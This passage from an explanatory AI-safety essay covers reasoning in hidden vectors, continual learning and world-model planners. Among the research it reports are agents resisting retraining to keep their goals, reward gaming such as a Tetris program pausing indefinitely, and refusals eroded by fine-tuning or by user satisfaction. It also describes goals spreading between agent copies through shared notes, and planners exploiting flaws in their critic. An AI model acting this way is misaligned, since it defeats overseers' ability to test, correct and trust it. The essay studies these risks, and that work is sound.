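Neither team tested loops as a replacement for writing. The Ouro models with the best reasoning scores were trained on 8.3 million example answers, many with written reasoning, and they write out a chain of thought while also looping. They need both. With no limit on how much it could write, the smaller model solved 72% of a set of olympiad problems with four loops and 2% with one. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the larger model scored 64.7%, while an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model that writes without looping scored 73.0%.

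### Has any leading model adopted this?

Research on both designs continued in 2026. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped model that learns only from whether its final output is right. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) followed in August. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model's vectors to match the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in words. The largest model in the study has 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

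One obstacle is that every loop is another full pass through the repeated layers, so waiting time grows with the number of loops, and so does memory use in standard software (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Training can also be unstable. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops and cut them to four after sudden jumps in the training error. They also tried reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and got no significant improvement.

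No leading developer is publicly known to use either design in a frontier model, though companies reveal little about their architectures. Written reasoning can also become harder to read without a change in architecture, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even the research models are a modest step from ordinary ones. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 forum post, uses the word "neuralese" only for models that can perform more than 10,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without passing the result through anything a person could read. By the post's count of five operations per layer, a large ordinary model performs about 470 for each token. By the same count, Huginn with 32 loops performs about 660, and Coconut with six vectors would perform fewer than 2,000 even on the largest version of GPT-2. People who worry about neuralese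 mostly worry about much longer chains of operations than anyone has demonstrated.

### How much can a vector carry?

People expect developers to want those longer chains because a vector can hold far more than a word. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or nearly 4,000 times as much.

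Both figures are upper limits, and actual use can be far lower. A token that the model had a 90% chance of writing carries only 0.15 bits. In a vector, changing the last binary digit of one number changes what is stored but hardly ever changes what the model does next. Information in a vector is useful only if training has taught some layers to write it and others to read it. Coconut's vectors had room for thousands of times more information than a word, but on the ProsQA puzzles the model scored only 0.4 percentage points higher with them than with blanks.

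Words also have advantages that this calculation leaves out. About 4,000 tokens can hold as much information as one vector, and reasoning models often write more than that, though it takes them longer. Discrete words may also be better for correcting errors, as the forum post notes. A slightly wrong hidden state will usually still produce the right word, whereas a slightly wrong vector passes its error on to the next step.

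### What researchers could still read

Without written reasoning, researchers would lose their easiest evidence about why a model did something. How much of it they could recover would depend partly on the model's design.

Ouro's training scores the predicted next word after every loop, so researchers can turn its state into words after any loop. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes its reasoning more faithful than a chain of thought, meaning that the visible steps lead to the answer. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and its answers after two loops matched its answers after four in only 361 of 1,000 cases. In an ordinary Qwen model that reasons in words, they could predict the final answer almost perfectly from an internal state. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

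The result shows that Ouro's later loops change its answers, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. An agreement of 36% means that the early answers were mostly the opposite of the later ones, perhaps because the early loops favored one label. Also, if a model's state translates to "no" after two loops and "yes" after four, we know that its answer changed but not why. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't edit the latent reasoning to see what followed, and had to use an indirect test.

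Coconut's vectors have no such link to the next word, but they are partly readable too. When Hao and colleagues translated the first vector for an arithmetic problem into tokens, it often corresponded to a number needed in an intermediate step. In Huginn, researchers can at least see which text takes more computation. Its state took about 3.5 more loops to settle for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. When someone asked it an unsafe question, its state settled most slowly at the words that made the question unsafe.

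The most detailed work on unspoken reasoning comes from ordinary models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied what Claude models compute between reading a prompt and writing the next word. For an internal vector h at a given layer, they asked which words it would make the model more likely to say, now or later. They measured how a small change in h affects the final layer, averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and computed

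word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the vector and W again turns it into scores for tokens.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method found "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the vector for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with one hidden step, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In an arithmetic problem with three operations, the two intermediate results and the answer appeared at progressively later layers, in the order they had to be calculated.

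The word-like part of a vector is small but has a disproportionate effect on the answer. In a further test with 90 prompts, it made up roughly 10–15% of the variation in the vectors that stood for the hidden step. Exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when the researchers exchanged the rest of the vector. That 28% fell to 6% when they stopped changes to the rest from spreading back into the word-like part.

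About 25 words are meaningfully active at a time. Choosing 25 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, if we ignore how active each one is. That is as much as 20 tokens can carry and about half a percent of what a vector of 4,096 numbers could store. This is a rough estimate of how much information Claude uses for deliberate reasoning, but it is probably a better guide than storage capacity.

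Much of what a model does bypasses these words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that without the part of its activity that encodes these words, Claude could chat normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and replacing number words often failed.

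The same method found the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. A method like this could replace some of the evidence that written reasoning provides. But Gurnee and colleagues applied it to ordinary transformers, mostly on problems with one or two hidden steps. No one knows whether it would work on thousands of steps in a model built for latent reasoning.

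### Would the goals change as well?

Reasoning in vectors could also remove something more basic than readability, the link between the model's reasoning and the character described by the persona selection model. When that character reasons in words, each step is a sentence that the model learned to write from human text, or at least from text that resembles it. Without words, the steps need not be anything the character would think, even if the final answer sounds just like the character.

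Developers can use a penalty to keep a model near its starting point during reinforcement learning. The penalty can cover written reasoning as well as the reply, because both consist of tokens, which have probabilities. A Coconut vector has no probability, so the same penalty would cover only the words that come after it. Training could then change the reasoning a great deal, while the penalty would reflect only changes in the answers. Developers could instead penalize changes in the vectors, much as CODI trains a model's vectors to be closer to a teacher's, but they would have to decide which changes matter.

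So far, there is no direct evidence that goals change in this way, and there is some reason to think they haven't changed much. The existing models all learned from ordinary text first, and Coconut and CODI learned latent reasoning from written examples. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing written steps with vectors, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. For now, models seem to need examples of human-like reasoning to learn latent reasoning.

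Gurnee and colleagues provide another reason for optimism. They trained a Claude model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and internal representations of words such as "honest" became active. Suppressing those representations undid most of the improvement. So Claude's silent reasoning uses some of the same concepts as its speech, and training what it says can change what it does without speaking.

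This connection may depend on every pass through an ordinary transformer ending in a word. Looped models mostly keep this link to words, since training ties their states closely to the next word. Coconut doesn't, because its vectors only have to help predict later words. If developers used reward to train a model on long chains of such vectors, I expect the model's concepts would drift further from human ones than a looped model's would, but nobody has tested this.

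Some people find it reassuring that humans can think without words and still have ordinary human motives. The forum post quotes Einstein saying that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and other people report having no inner voice. But people don't get their motives from text, so they are less likely to lose them when they think without it. It is unclear whether a language model would still resemble us after long stretches of reasoning that training no longer compares with anything people wrote.

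One safety result from Zhu and colleagues seems to favor latent reasoning. They gave Ouro 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. The replies became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight. At four loops, the smaller Ouro reasoning model gave three replies with the worst rating and the larger one gave one. An ordinary Qwen model with 4 billion weights also gave three.

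Ouro's improvement in safety with more loops could come from better understanding, without any change in goals. With more loops, its internal states for harmful and harmless requests moved further apart, and its worst replies tended to be to requests near the boundary between the two. A model whose aversion to harm stayed the same would still refuse more often as it got better at recognizing harm. General ability can't be the whole explanation, because Ouro's scores on other tests dropped slightly beyond four loops while its safety kept improving. A judge may also rate garbled replies as less harmful, which could account for some of that improvement. Since Ouro's weights are public, researchers could ask it to rank the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* at each number of loops, which would come much closer to measuring its preferences.

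### The dispute over alignment

This matters in practice only if developers switch to models that reason in vectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect a switch and seven to doubt it. Besides the capacity of vectors, the strongest reason to expect one is that post-training is growing. During pretraining, a transformer can process all the tokens of a document at once, but a model whose next step depends on its last hidden state has to process them in order. This disadvantage is smaller in post-training, where even ordinary models write their attempts one token at a time and usually get one reward for the whole attempt. A long-run reason to switch is that a model that can reason in both vectors and words can do everything a model restricted to words can, sometimes more efficiently.

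Reasoning in words also has advantages. People have written down an enormous amount of it, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code that people can use. A model whose internal concepts were far from ours would need extra work to translate them, while one whose concepts were close to ours would gain less from reasoning in vectors. Readable reasoning has commercial value too, since it helps customers see why a model ignored an instruction. One reader added that a model can inspect its own written reasoning, find the mistake and try again, which might be harder with vectors.

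The post's author reached no firm conclusion, but doubted that companies would keep readable reasoning for safety's sake if latent reasoning turned out to be much more capable. That seems right. A small advantage probably wouldn't justify retraining everything, but a large one would put every company under pressure to follow the first to switch. Alignment researchers therefore can't assume that the switch will never happen.

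Some people think they might even welcome reasoning in vectors, because of how models that reason in words are trained. Such a model picks each token at random, so developers can't calculate how a small change in the weights would have altered the answer through those picks. They usually train the reasoning by reward instead. No program can check a task like writing jokes, so the reward has to come from a network that the model may learn to fool.

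Vectors involve no random picks. Developers could collect good jokes written by people, let the model reason through vectors h₁ to hₖ before each one, and adjust the whole chain to increase

log P(y | x, h₁, …, hₖ),

where x is the request and y is the human joke. This is the same kind of score as in pretraining, and it leaves no grader to fool. It would also keep more of the training as imitation of people, which is what Byrnes thinks makes today's chat models as nice as they are.

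Critics reply that developers could do something similar with written reasoning by rewarding a model for giving the human joke a high probability. That also avoids a grader that can be fooled, so the advantage of vectors may be mostly efficiency. The method also works poorly for some tasks. If a thousand different jokes would be good answers, reasoning toward one of them rarely helps to predict the one in the collection. And over long chains, the corrections that training sends backward tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control, a problem that has affected recurrent networks for decades.

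A more serious objection is that imitating good answers constrains only the answers. Two models could produce the same jokes through very different reasoning, and the difference would be harder to detect if they reasoned in vectors. The proposal also helps least where the stakes are highest, as with agents that run a business or repair software. Such an agent has to learn from the results of its actions, and human examples won't cover most of the situations it gets into. Developers would still have to train it by reward, so whatever succeeded would shape its latent reasoning.

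## What changes if a model keeps learning after release?

An agent that learns from the results of its actions can keep learning after its developer releases it. Continual learning means any lasting change to a model's weights or memory while people are using it. Continual learning undermines the fifth lesson, that one round of testing covers a model's goals. Whether a model that started from human text keeps human-like goals then depends on how later learning changes it.

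### Where the learning is stored

Researchers at Aether, an AI safety group, survey how models could keep learning after release in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts. The simplest method they consider stores notes outside the network and doesn't change the network itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md when it starts work, so an instruction saved there on Monday still affects what it does on Friday. A larger memory bank also needs a search step to find the notes relevant to the current task and add them to the prompt.

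The sequence's fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, describes a more systematic version from Biddulph and Carroll. A second model reads a batch of the first model's answers and the reward each one earned, then rewrites the first model's instructions so that its answers earn more reward. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that most of the field now treats continual learning as a problem of managing the model's context.

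Notes don't have to be in words. Cartridges, a method from 2025, trains a small set of vectors to affect the model's predictions as a long document would. People can't read these vectors, though they may know which document each set came from.

A model can also store what it learns in a small number of extra weights. The usual technique, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

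W + B · A

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the add-on contains 262,144, or about 1.6% as many. SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, uses add-ons like this. The model reads a new passage, writes its own study material about it, and trains on that material. It then has to answer questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning favors the kinds of study material that led to better answers.

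The most far-reaching option is to keep changing the main weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a network into blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks absorb recent experience while slow ones preserve older knowledge. In 2026 another team, also led by a researcher named Wang, described a system that trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on its users' reactions. If a user replies that the agent should have checked a file first, the system adds this hint to the original request and recalculates the probability of each token in the agent's earlier answer. Training then makes tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it.

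| Where the learning is stored | Example | Can people read it? | How can a developer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes outside the model | CLAUDE.md | Yes, if the notes are in words | Delete or edit the notes |
| Add-on weights | SEAL | Not directly | Remove the add-on |
| Main weights | Nested Learning | Not directly | Restore an earlier copy and lose everything learned since |

Written notes are already widely used. Changing a released model's weights is much rarer, but Cursor, which makes programming software, has retrained its Composer model on data from real coding sessions as often as every five hours. No leading general-purpose chat model is publicly known to change its weights as people talk to it.

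One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan says forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be, partly because large models have room to learn new things without disturbing old ones. She thinks the bigger problem is that most current methods, including add-on weights, work for a single step and don't build on one another.

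Byrnes doubts that notes could support an AI that invents new fields and then builds further fields on those. Its pretraining text would contain nothing about these fields, and he doesn't believe a model could work with centuries' worth of unfamiliar knowledge through its prompt alone. The Aether researchers find it plausible that notes will be enough to automate most office work. If both are right, the agents whose goals could change most would be doing research inside AI companies, where outsiders would have little chance to examine them.

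### How goals could change on the job

Aether's *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals could change: training data the developer didn't choose, an agent's reasoning about its own aims, and the spread of goals between copies of a model.

Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good character. A model that keeps learning after release trains on the work it is given, and is rewarded for whatever counts as doing that work well. People change under similar pressures. Someone who bills by the hour, for example, can become less honest about how long things take. One of the OpenClaw experiments already has doubtful incentives. It trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

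Goals could also drift without anyone setting a bad incentive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses a request, after which the user says they are a security professional and need the code for a test. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. Suppose 98 of every 100 such users are honest. Giving in pleases those 98 and probably the two dishonest ones as well. The harm those two go on to do happens elsewhere, so it never lowers the assistant's reward.

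Emergent misalignment suggests that a lesson like this could spread beyond the job. The Aether researchers suggest that, as a safeguard, companies could give a model a little character training every day before redeploying it.

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians, for example, start from ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. This kind of reasoning can lead someone to care about animals, but it can also lead them to conclude that killing everyone would be good because it would end all suffering.

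A chat model would have many occasions for such reasoning. Being helpful, being honest and avoiding harm sometimes conflict, and a model could resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. Anthropic encourages reflection in the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, where it says it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them. A change in beliefs could also unsettle a value, for example if a model that cares about conscious beings becomes convinced that consciousness doesn't exist. Until recently, any such conclusion was lost when the conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory can save it.

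There is little evidence about whether this would happen. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists possible experiments. One would train a model to have different goals in different situations and then put it in a situation where they conflict. Another would ask a model to revise a list of principles, then ask a fresh copy to revise the result, and so on until the copies stopped making changes. The post also takes seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on strategy, or that a model with a good enough character will keep it however much it reflects.

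Even if an agent revised its aims, the new ones might still resemble aims found in human text. The arguments that lead from common-sense morality to utilitarianism are in the pretraining data, along with the objections to them. A model that followed these arguments would adopt a goal that some people have held, though perhaps not one its developer wanted. Conclusions that no philosopher has reached would be harder to predict.

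The remaining route is from one copy of a model to another. The writer Adele Lopez has documented "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to share prompts that bring out the same character in other people's chats. At present these characters need humans to spread them. Shared memory would remove that need, and several Claude Code agents working on one task can already share memory through a CLAUDE.md file.

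Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, argues that some goals would spread more easily than others. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to give later copies the same goal, but a copy that only wants to finish a spreadsheet does not. How far a goal spreads would depend on how many other copies each copy with the goal passes it to before someone deletes its notes. If the average is 1.2, a single copy with the goal leads to about 237 new ones in the thirtieth round of spreading. If it is 0.9, the goal will probably die out.

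Nobody has measured this number for real agents. Spiral personas are weak evidence about it, because they spread by appealing to people, and a note that appeals to a lonely user might have no effect on another copy of the model. Keeping notes in words makes a spreading goal easier to notice but also easier to copy. An agent whose character is stored in a few text files could start new agents elsewhere without stealing any weights.

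### Sliding back toward the text

The best experimental evidence on drift comes from fine-tuning, which resembles a short period of continual learning. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues investigated which training examples cause this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Findings of ACL 2026).

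For each example, they calculated the gradient, which shows how the model's error on that example would respond to a small change in each weight. Its size is

G = ‖∇L(x, y; θ₀)‖,

where L is the model's error when it predicts answer y to request x, and θ₀ stands for the weights of the released chat model. Roughly speaking, a large G means that the answer is very different from what the model would have written.

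Researchers took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and picked three sets of 3,000: those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, and a random selection. They fine-tuned two chat models on each set, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
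| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The researchers then compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained models and the released chat models. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which did the most harm to safety, left the models closer to the pretrained models and further from the chat models than training on examples with gradients near the median. In Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 for the largest gradients and 0.18 for those near the median. The divergence from the chat model was 0.25 and 0.17, respectively. Llama showed the same pattern.

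Ji and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), had already named this tendency elasticity and compared it to a set of connected springs. In their analysis, when further training changes a model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data would change 10,000 times as much. The comparison with springs is a little misleading, because a frozen model doesn't return to an earlier state by itself and changes only with more training.

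Bach and colleagues have weaker evidence for reversion than for the decline in safety. In Qwen, the KL measure was nearly the same for the set with the largest gradients (0.14) as for the random set (0.15). In the weights themselves, they found a modest sign of reversion in the final layer and none in the middle layers. The high-gradient examples were also typically tasks whose correct answer is a word or two, where a chat model tends to write a paragraph. A model trained on these may resemble its base model simply because it has lost its chatty style. The training also teaches it to skip the opening sentence, where a refusal would normally appear, so the short format could explain part of the decline in safety too.

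To imitate longer learning, the researchers fine-tuned three models on four datasets in a row, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the models complied with 36.7%, 44.2% and 16.6% of harmful requests. When they trained the models only on examples with moderate gradients, the rates fell to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. A KL penalty for drifting from the released model hardly helped two of the models and made the third slightly worse. The models refused less often after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they acquired a new aim.

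Chan mentions a more complete reversion, in which Jack Morris trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI chat model, on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a base model.

Continued learning can move a model back toward what it learned from its pretraining text, or further away from it. Moving back isn't necessarily safe, because the model could still take on a range of human characters but would lose the preference among them that post-training gave it. Research on personas would still apply to that model, but much less to one that had drifted toward goals that nothing in the text suggested.

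Developers could get a rough idea of whether a model is reverting or learning something new by measuring its divergence from both the released version and the base model. If it moves away from the released version and toward the base model, it is reverting. If it moves away from both, it has learned something new, although that may be a skill rather than a goal.

### Does drift add up?

Suppose a model receives 1,000 updates and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a lasting bad change. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such change is

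1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The calculation shows how a tiny risk can add up when a developer takes it repeatedly. But it assumes that nothing undoes a bad change and that no update affects how risky the next one is.

Suppose instead that once a model has gone wrong, each later update has a 5% chance of putting it right, either because the developer repeats its character training or because the model reverts. The share of the time that it spends in a bad state then settles at

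0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%.

The model will probably still go wrong at some point during the 1,000 updates, but at any given moment it is very likely to be fine.

Deliberate correction only works on changes that somebody can detect. If developers immediately repair nine out of ten bad changes but never notice the tenth, the risk of a lasting change falls to 0.01% per update. The chance of at least one lasting change is then 9.5% over 1,000 updates, but it is back to 63% over 10,000.

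Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, studied this problem by simulating 10,000 agents. Each agent began aligned and had its own drift rate, which was its chance of becoming misaligned at each step. Some misaligned agents were detectable, and the simulation replaced them with aligned agents whose drift rates were drawn from the current population. Fast drifters were soon caught and slow drifters came to dominate the population, so alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, dropping about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. When the starting population contained fewer slow drifters, undetectable misalignment built up much faster.

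Clymer and his coauthors think current models probably don't generally drift into misalignment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, but its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Most of the misbehavior they have seen seems to come from a persona in the pretraining data or from something that reinforcement learning rewarded, rather than from a goal that arose by chance. We would expect this if the text-anchoring claim is right. They add that more powerful systems might behave differently.

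Updates can also make one another more dangerous. Peng and colleagues, whose work Bach and colleagues rely on, found that a chat model's refusals survive random changes to its weights up to a certain size and then suddenly collapse. A hundred harmless updates could bring a model close to that point, and the next one to cross it would seem to have caused all the damage. Updates may also change the model in the same direction, as with the coding assistant, whose users keep teaching it the same lesson.

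Byrnes has a different reason to think most errors won't last. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he considers a brain-like agent that learns from reward for as long as it runs. It judges plans with a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that may be badly wrong about an unfamiliar plan. But as soon as the agent carries out the plan, the actual reward corrects the critic, and the situation is no longer unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks researchers who study language models worry too much about such errors because they picture an AI that is trained once and then released.

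He makes two exceptions. An agent may take an irreversible action, such as editing its own reward function or building another AI, before the correction comes. It may also deliberately avoid the experience that would change it, as people do when they refuse a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

These exceptions include many of the cases that matter most for safety. An agent that cares about its present goals has a reason to avoid anything that might change them, including retraining. Constant feedback also corrects an agent only toward its reward, whether or not that reward is what its developers intended. In the coding assistant's case, constant feedback wears down its refusals. Byrnes himself expects reward functions to be badly specified, and he warns that even an agent with good intentions becomes a different agent as it learns.

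### What one-time testing can still establish

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares safety test results for a continually learning model to something with a half-life, since they become less reliable as the model changes. Developers could test the model repeatedly, but thorough tests are expensive, and a model that learns from them may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. Developers might run cheaper checks after every update. For example, if researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check whether those features were still there. But present methods for finding such features were designed for networks that don't change.

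A test before release can still show whether the starting point is sound. If it is, the developer has a version to go back to, although doing so discards more useful experience the longer the model has been learning. Serious failures are also worth finding at this stage, because there is little reason to expect the model's ordinary work to fix them.

The results would stay relevant for longer if the model could change only by a limited amount. The Oxford group suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version and evaluating it again whenever it exceeds that limit. The limit is hard to choose, since a KL divergence of just 0.25 from the released Qwen model coincided with a nearly ninefold rise in compliance with harmful requests.

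Testers can also examine how a model learns. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) to put a model through many simulated sessions and train a second model to forecast how its behavior will change. They warn that small differences in experience might lead to very different results, and that the trials might miss some of the ways a model could end up. It is also hard to simulate months of memories in which one event led to another.

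Such trials would have to be very long. If testers run 1,000 independent updates and see no bad change, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.3% per update. But at 0.3%, the chance of at least one bad change in the next 1,000 updates would be 95%. To be equally confident that this chance was below 5%, they would need nearly 60,000 trial updates with no bad change. Real users would also have to resemble the simulated ones.

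One-time testing can reveal the most about an agent that learns only by writing notes, because its weights don't change after the test. Testers can write the most corrupting notes they can think of and see what the agent does after reading them. They can't try every note, but the developer can read the agent's later notes and compare them with the ones that caused trouble in testing.

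## What changes if an agent plans with a world model?

An agent's notes show a developer what it has learned, but give only indirect evidence of its goals. Some researchers want to build agents whose goal is a separate part of the program. One component would predict the result of each possible action, and another would score the predictions. Such an agent could read as much human text as a chat model does without taking any of its goals from that text.

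### The planning loop

The component that makes the predictions is a world model, f. Given the current state of the world s and an action a, it outputs a predicted next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

A cost function C gives every predicted state a number, and lower is better. (Researchers who work with rewards use the opposite sign.) A planner then searches for the actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ that minimize

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₖ) + V(sₖ).

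Here V is the critic, a learned estimate of the total cost after step k. It is needed because no planner can simulate the whole future. The agent takes the first action in the plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door in 40 seconds by the path or 25 seconds across a flower bed. If C counts only seconds, the robot will cross the flower bed. Even if its world model correctly predicts that the owner will be furious, the robot will still take that route unless C includes the owner's feelings or the model predicts that the anger will slow the robot down.

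### Where the goal sits in existing designs

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a world model of this kind. One network turns the program's observations into a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward for each move, and a third estimates how promising a position is and which moves to consider. A tree search uses all three to look ahead. The goal comes only from the game's score. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if the reward were always zero, MuZero would keep making random moves forever.

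Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer agents, which use their world models for practice. The model learns to predict images and rewards, and the agent trains a critic and an actor, the network that chooses actions, on sequences the model generates. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly, without searching. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft with no human examples, using rewards for the tools and materials needed along the way. Dreamer 4 (2025) also learned to collect diamonds, but without playing the game during training. It learned from recordings of human players, first by imitating them and then by reinforcement learning inside its world model. So some of its behavior comes from people, though not from anything they wrote.

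The most ambitious proposal is that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the cost into two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for physical damage, a low battery and dangerous heat, and others that make it curious, fond of human company and distressed by human pain. The trainable cost (TC) is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun wants IC to stay fixed so that the agent's behavior can't drift. However, another module, the configurator, may adjust IC to suit the situation, so even a fixed set of drives could produce different priorities at different times.

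| Design | What the developer specifies | What the agent learns from it | Does it search before acting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | The game's score | Predicted rewards and a critic | Yes |
| Dreamer | A reward for the task | Predicted rewards, a critic and an actor | No |
| LeCun's proposal | The intrinsic cost | A critic, and habits copied from earlier plans | When habits aren't enough |

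### Knowing what people want without wanting it

A planner could learn what people want without coming to want it itself, as in Byrnes's example of the line for ice cream. The cost function scores the planner's predictions, so the planner might use what it knows about people's hopes and fears to comfort or manipulate them, depending on which scored better.

Two planners could even share a world model and have opposite goals. A developer could produce such a pair by copying an agent and changing the sign of C, whereas the earlier example of two networks with identical representations and reversed rankings was artificial. The sixth lesson, that goals are similar across models, would then depend on whether developers wrote similar objectives. Emergent misalignment would also need a new explanation. Rewarding a planner for cheating would teach it to expect reward from cheating, but without a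 character, there is no obvious reason it would become malicious in general.

Byrnes worries most about what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would use the same learning methods as the human brain and could found a science or run a company for years without help. In *Foom & Doom 2* he classes it as a kind of reinforcement learning with a world model and a critic, and expects its safety problems to resemble MuZero's more than a chat model's. He thinks people already work this way. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply a reward function that makes pain bad and food good, and that somehow also produces compassion. He guesses that the part that produces compassion would take a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what that code would be.

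A programmer who built such an agent would have to write a reward function. Byrnes argues that this would bring back specification gaming, which many people stopped worrying about once chatbots seemed to understand what users meant. A coding assistant asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will usually not delete everything in it, but an agent rewarded by a program that counts leaks has no reason to avoid that solution. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

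Byrnes argues that a clever solution the programmer didn't think of and a loophole the programmer didn't close do not differ in principle, so a search that finds one will find the other. The history of game-playing programs supports this well. It supports his fears about powerful agents less clearly, because programmers usually noticed the loopholes and closed them. Byrnes answers that an agent able to plan around obstacles would also plan around its programmers.

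He is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky in one respect, because programmers would write an AI's innate drives themselves, which removes one of the two stages at which a goal can go wrong. Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, by selecting innate drives that then shaped those desires during each person's life.

### Searching with an imperfect critic

Even a well-written objective has to pass through a critic that makes mistakes, and a planner tends to choose plans that benefit from those mistakes. Suppose n plans are equally good, and the critic's score for each contains an independent error ε from a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. If a higher score is better, the winner is simply the plan with the largest error. On average, the planner overrates it by

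E[max(ε₁, …, εₙ)].

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Overrating does no harm in this example, since every plan is equally good. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors and also follow a normal distribution, about half of the top-scoring plan's apparent advantage is real. With 10,000 plans, the top one would score about 5.4 above average and be about 2.7 better than average. More search therefore still finds better plans, although the forecasts become too optimistic.

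Errors in real networks may be much less evenly spread. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the critic and scores 10, although carrying it out would be disastrous. A planner that compares 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. A planner that uses the same critic to compare 10,000 plans will almost certainly find one, and will choose it, because ordinary plans hardly ever score that high.

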